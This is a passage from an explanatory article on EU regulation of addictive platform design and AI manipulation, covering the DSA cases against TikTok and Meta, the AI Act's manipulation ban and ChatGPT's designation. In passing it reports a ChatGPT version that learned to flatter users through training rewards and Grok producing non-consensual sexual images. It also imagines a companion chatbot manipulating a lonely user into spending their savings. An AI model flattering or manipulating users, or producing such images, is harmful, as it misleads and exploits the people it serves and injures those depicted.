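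The Commission opened the TikTok case in February 2024, so a user who was 15 then is now 17 or 18. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. Companies can also end a case by offering binding commitments. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches* notes that TikTok did this over advertising transparency in December 2025. Even this route can be slow, as a Meta case took two years and seven months to produce a far smaller concession than redesigning a feed. On 30 November 2026, Meta agreed to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

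A final decision would probably go to court, where the companies have a serious argument. In a client briefing, the law firm Slaughter and May points out that the Act mentions addictive design only in its recitals, the introductory passages that have no formal legal force. The firm argues that a company should be able to know with reasonable certainty how to comply, and that neither the Act nor any guidance spells out this risk. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable. *TikTok under the DSA*, a legal analysis from February 2026, takes the opposite view and places the scrutiny of TikTok's design squarely within the Act's rules on systemic risk.

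The binding text supports the Commission on the main point, since it covers risks to physical and mental well-being that stem from a service's design. It gives the Commission much less support on how much a company has to do about those risks. TikTok could reasonably argue that nobody told it in 2024 to stop using watch time.

New legislation may settle some of this. Martin reports that the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would prohibit platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation inspired this provision. As described, it looks easy to satisfy, because a platform could add one survey question and give the answers a tiny weight. Isola expects a separate Digital Fairness Act to give consumers effective ways to switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

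### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The words "or the effect" mean that a system can breach the ban even if nobody wanted to distort behaviour. In its guidelines on the ban, the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for example because people rewarded them during training. The flattering version of ChatGPT learned to flatter users in roughly that way.

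The other conditions are demanding. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under the Act's recitals, this means a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and such harm can accumulate over time.

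An eating disorder could meet that standard, but four minutes of lost sleep a night almost certainly would not, even if millions of people lost them. The ban also requires an authority to establish what people would otherwise have decided, which is disputed and, for a feed, much harder to prove than a poor risk assessment. All three findings against TikTok and Meta rest on the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's ban applies to companies of any size, so it may be more useful against a small companion chatbot that talks a lonely user into spending their savings.

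### Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

Peers reports that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. The duties that come with listing begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they are only now starting to apply to OpenAI. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks to its users' mental well-being, and the Commission could in principle ask how the company measures ChatGPT's flattery, as it asked TikTok about night-time use.

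How far this applies to ChatGPT may be disputed, because the Commission designated it as a search engine. When a woman asks whether she was right to walk out of a family dinner, ChatGPT may answer without searching. OpenAI could argue that such conversations are a different service. The Commission could reply that the same model produces both kinds of answer, and that the Act also covers a search engine's "related systems".

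Chatbots inside platforms already on the list pose less of a problem. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, Scott and Jahangir report, and Google added users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its 2026 risk assessment. A stand-alone companion app with a few million European users would fall below the threshold, no matter how attached its users became.
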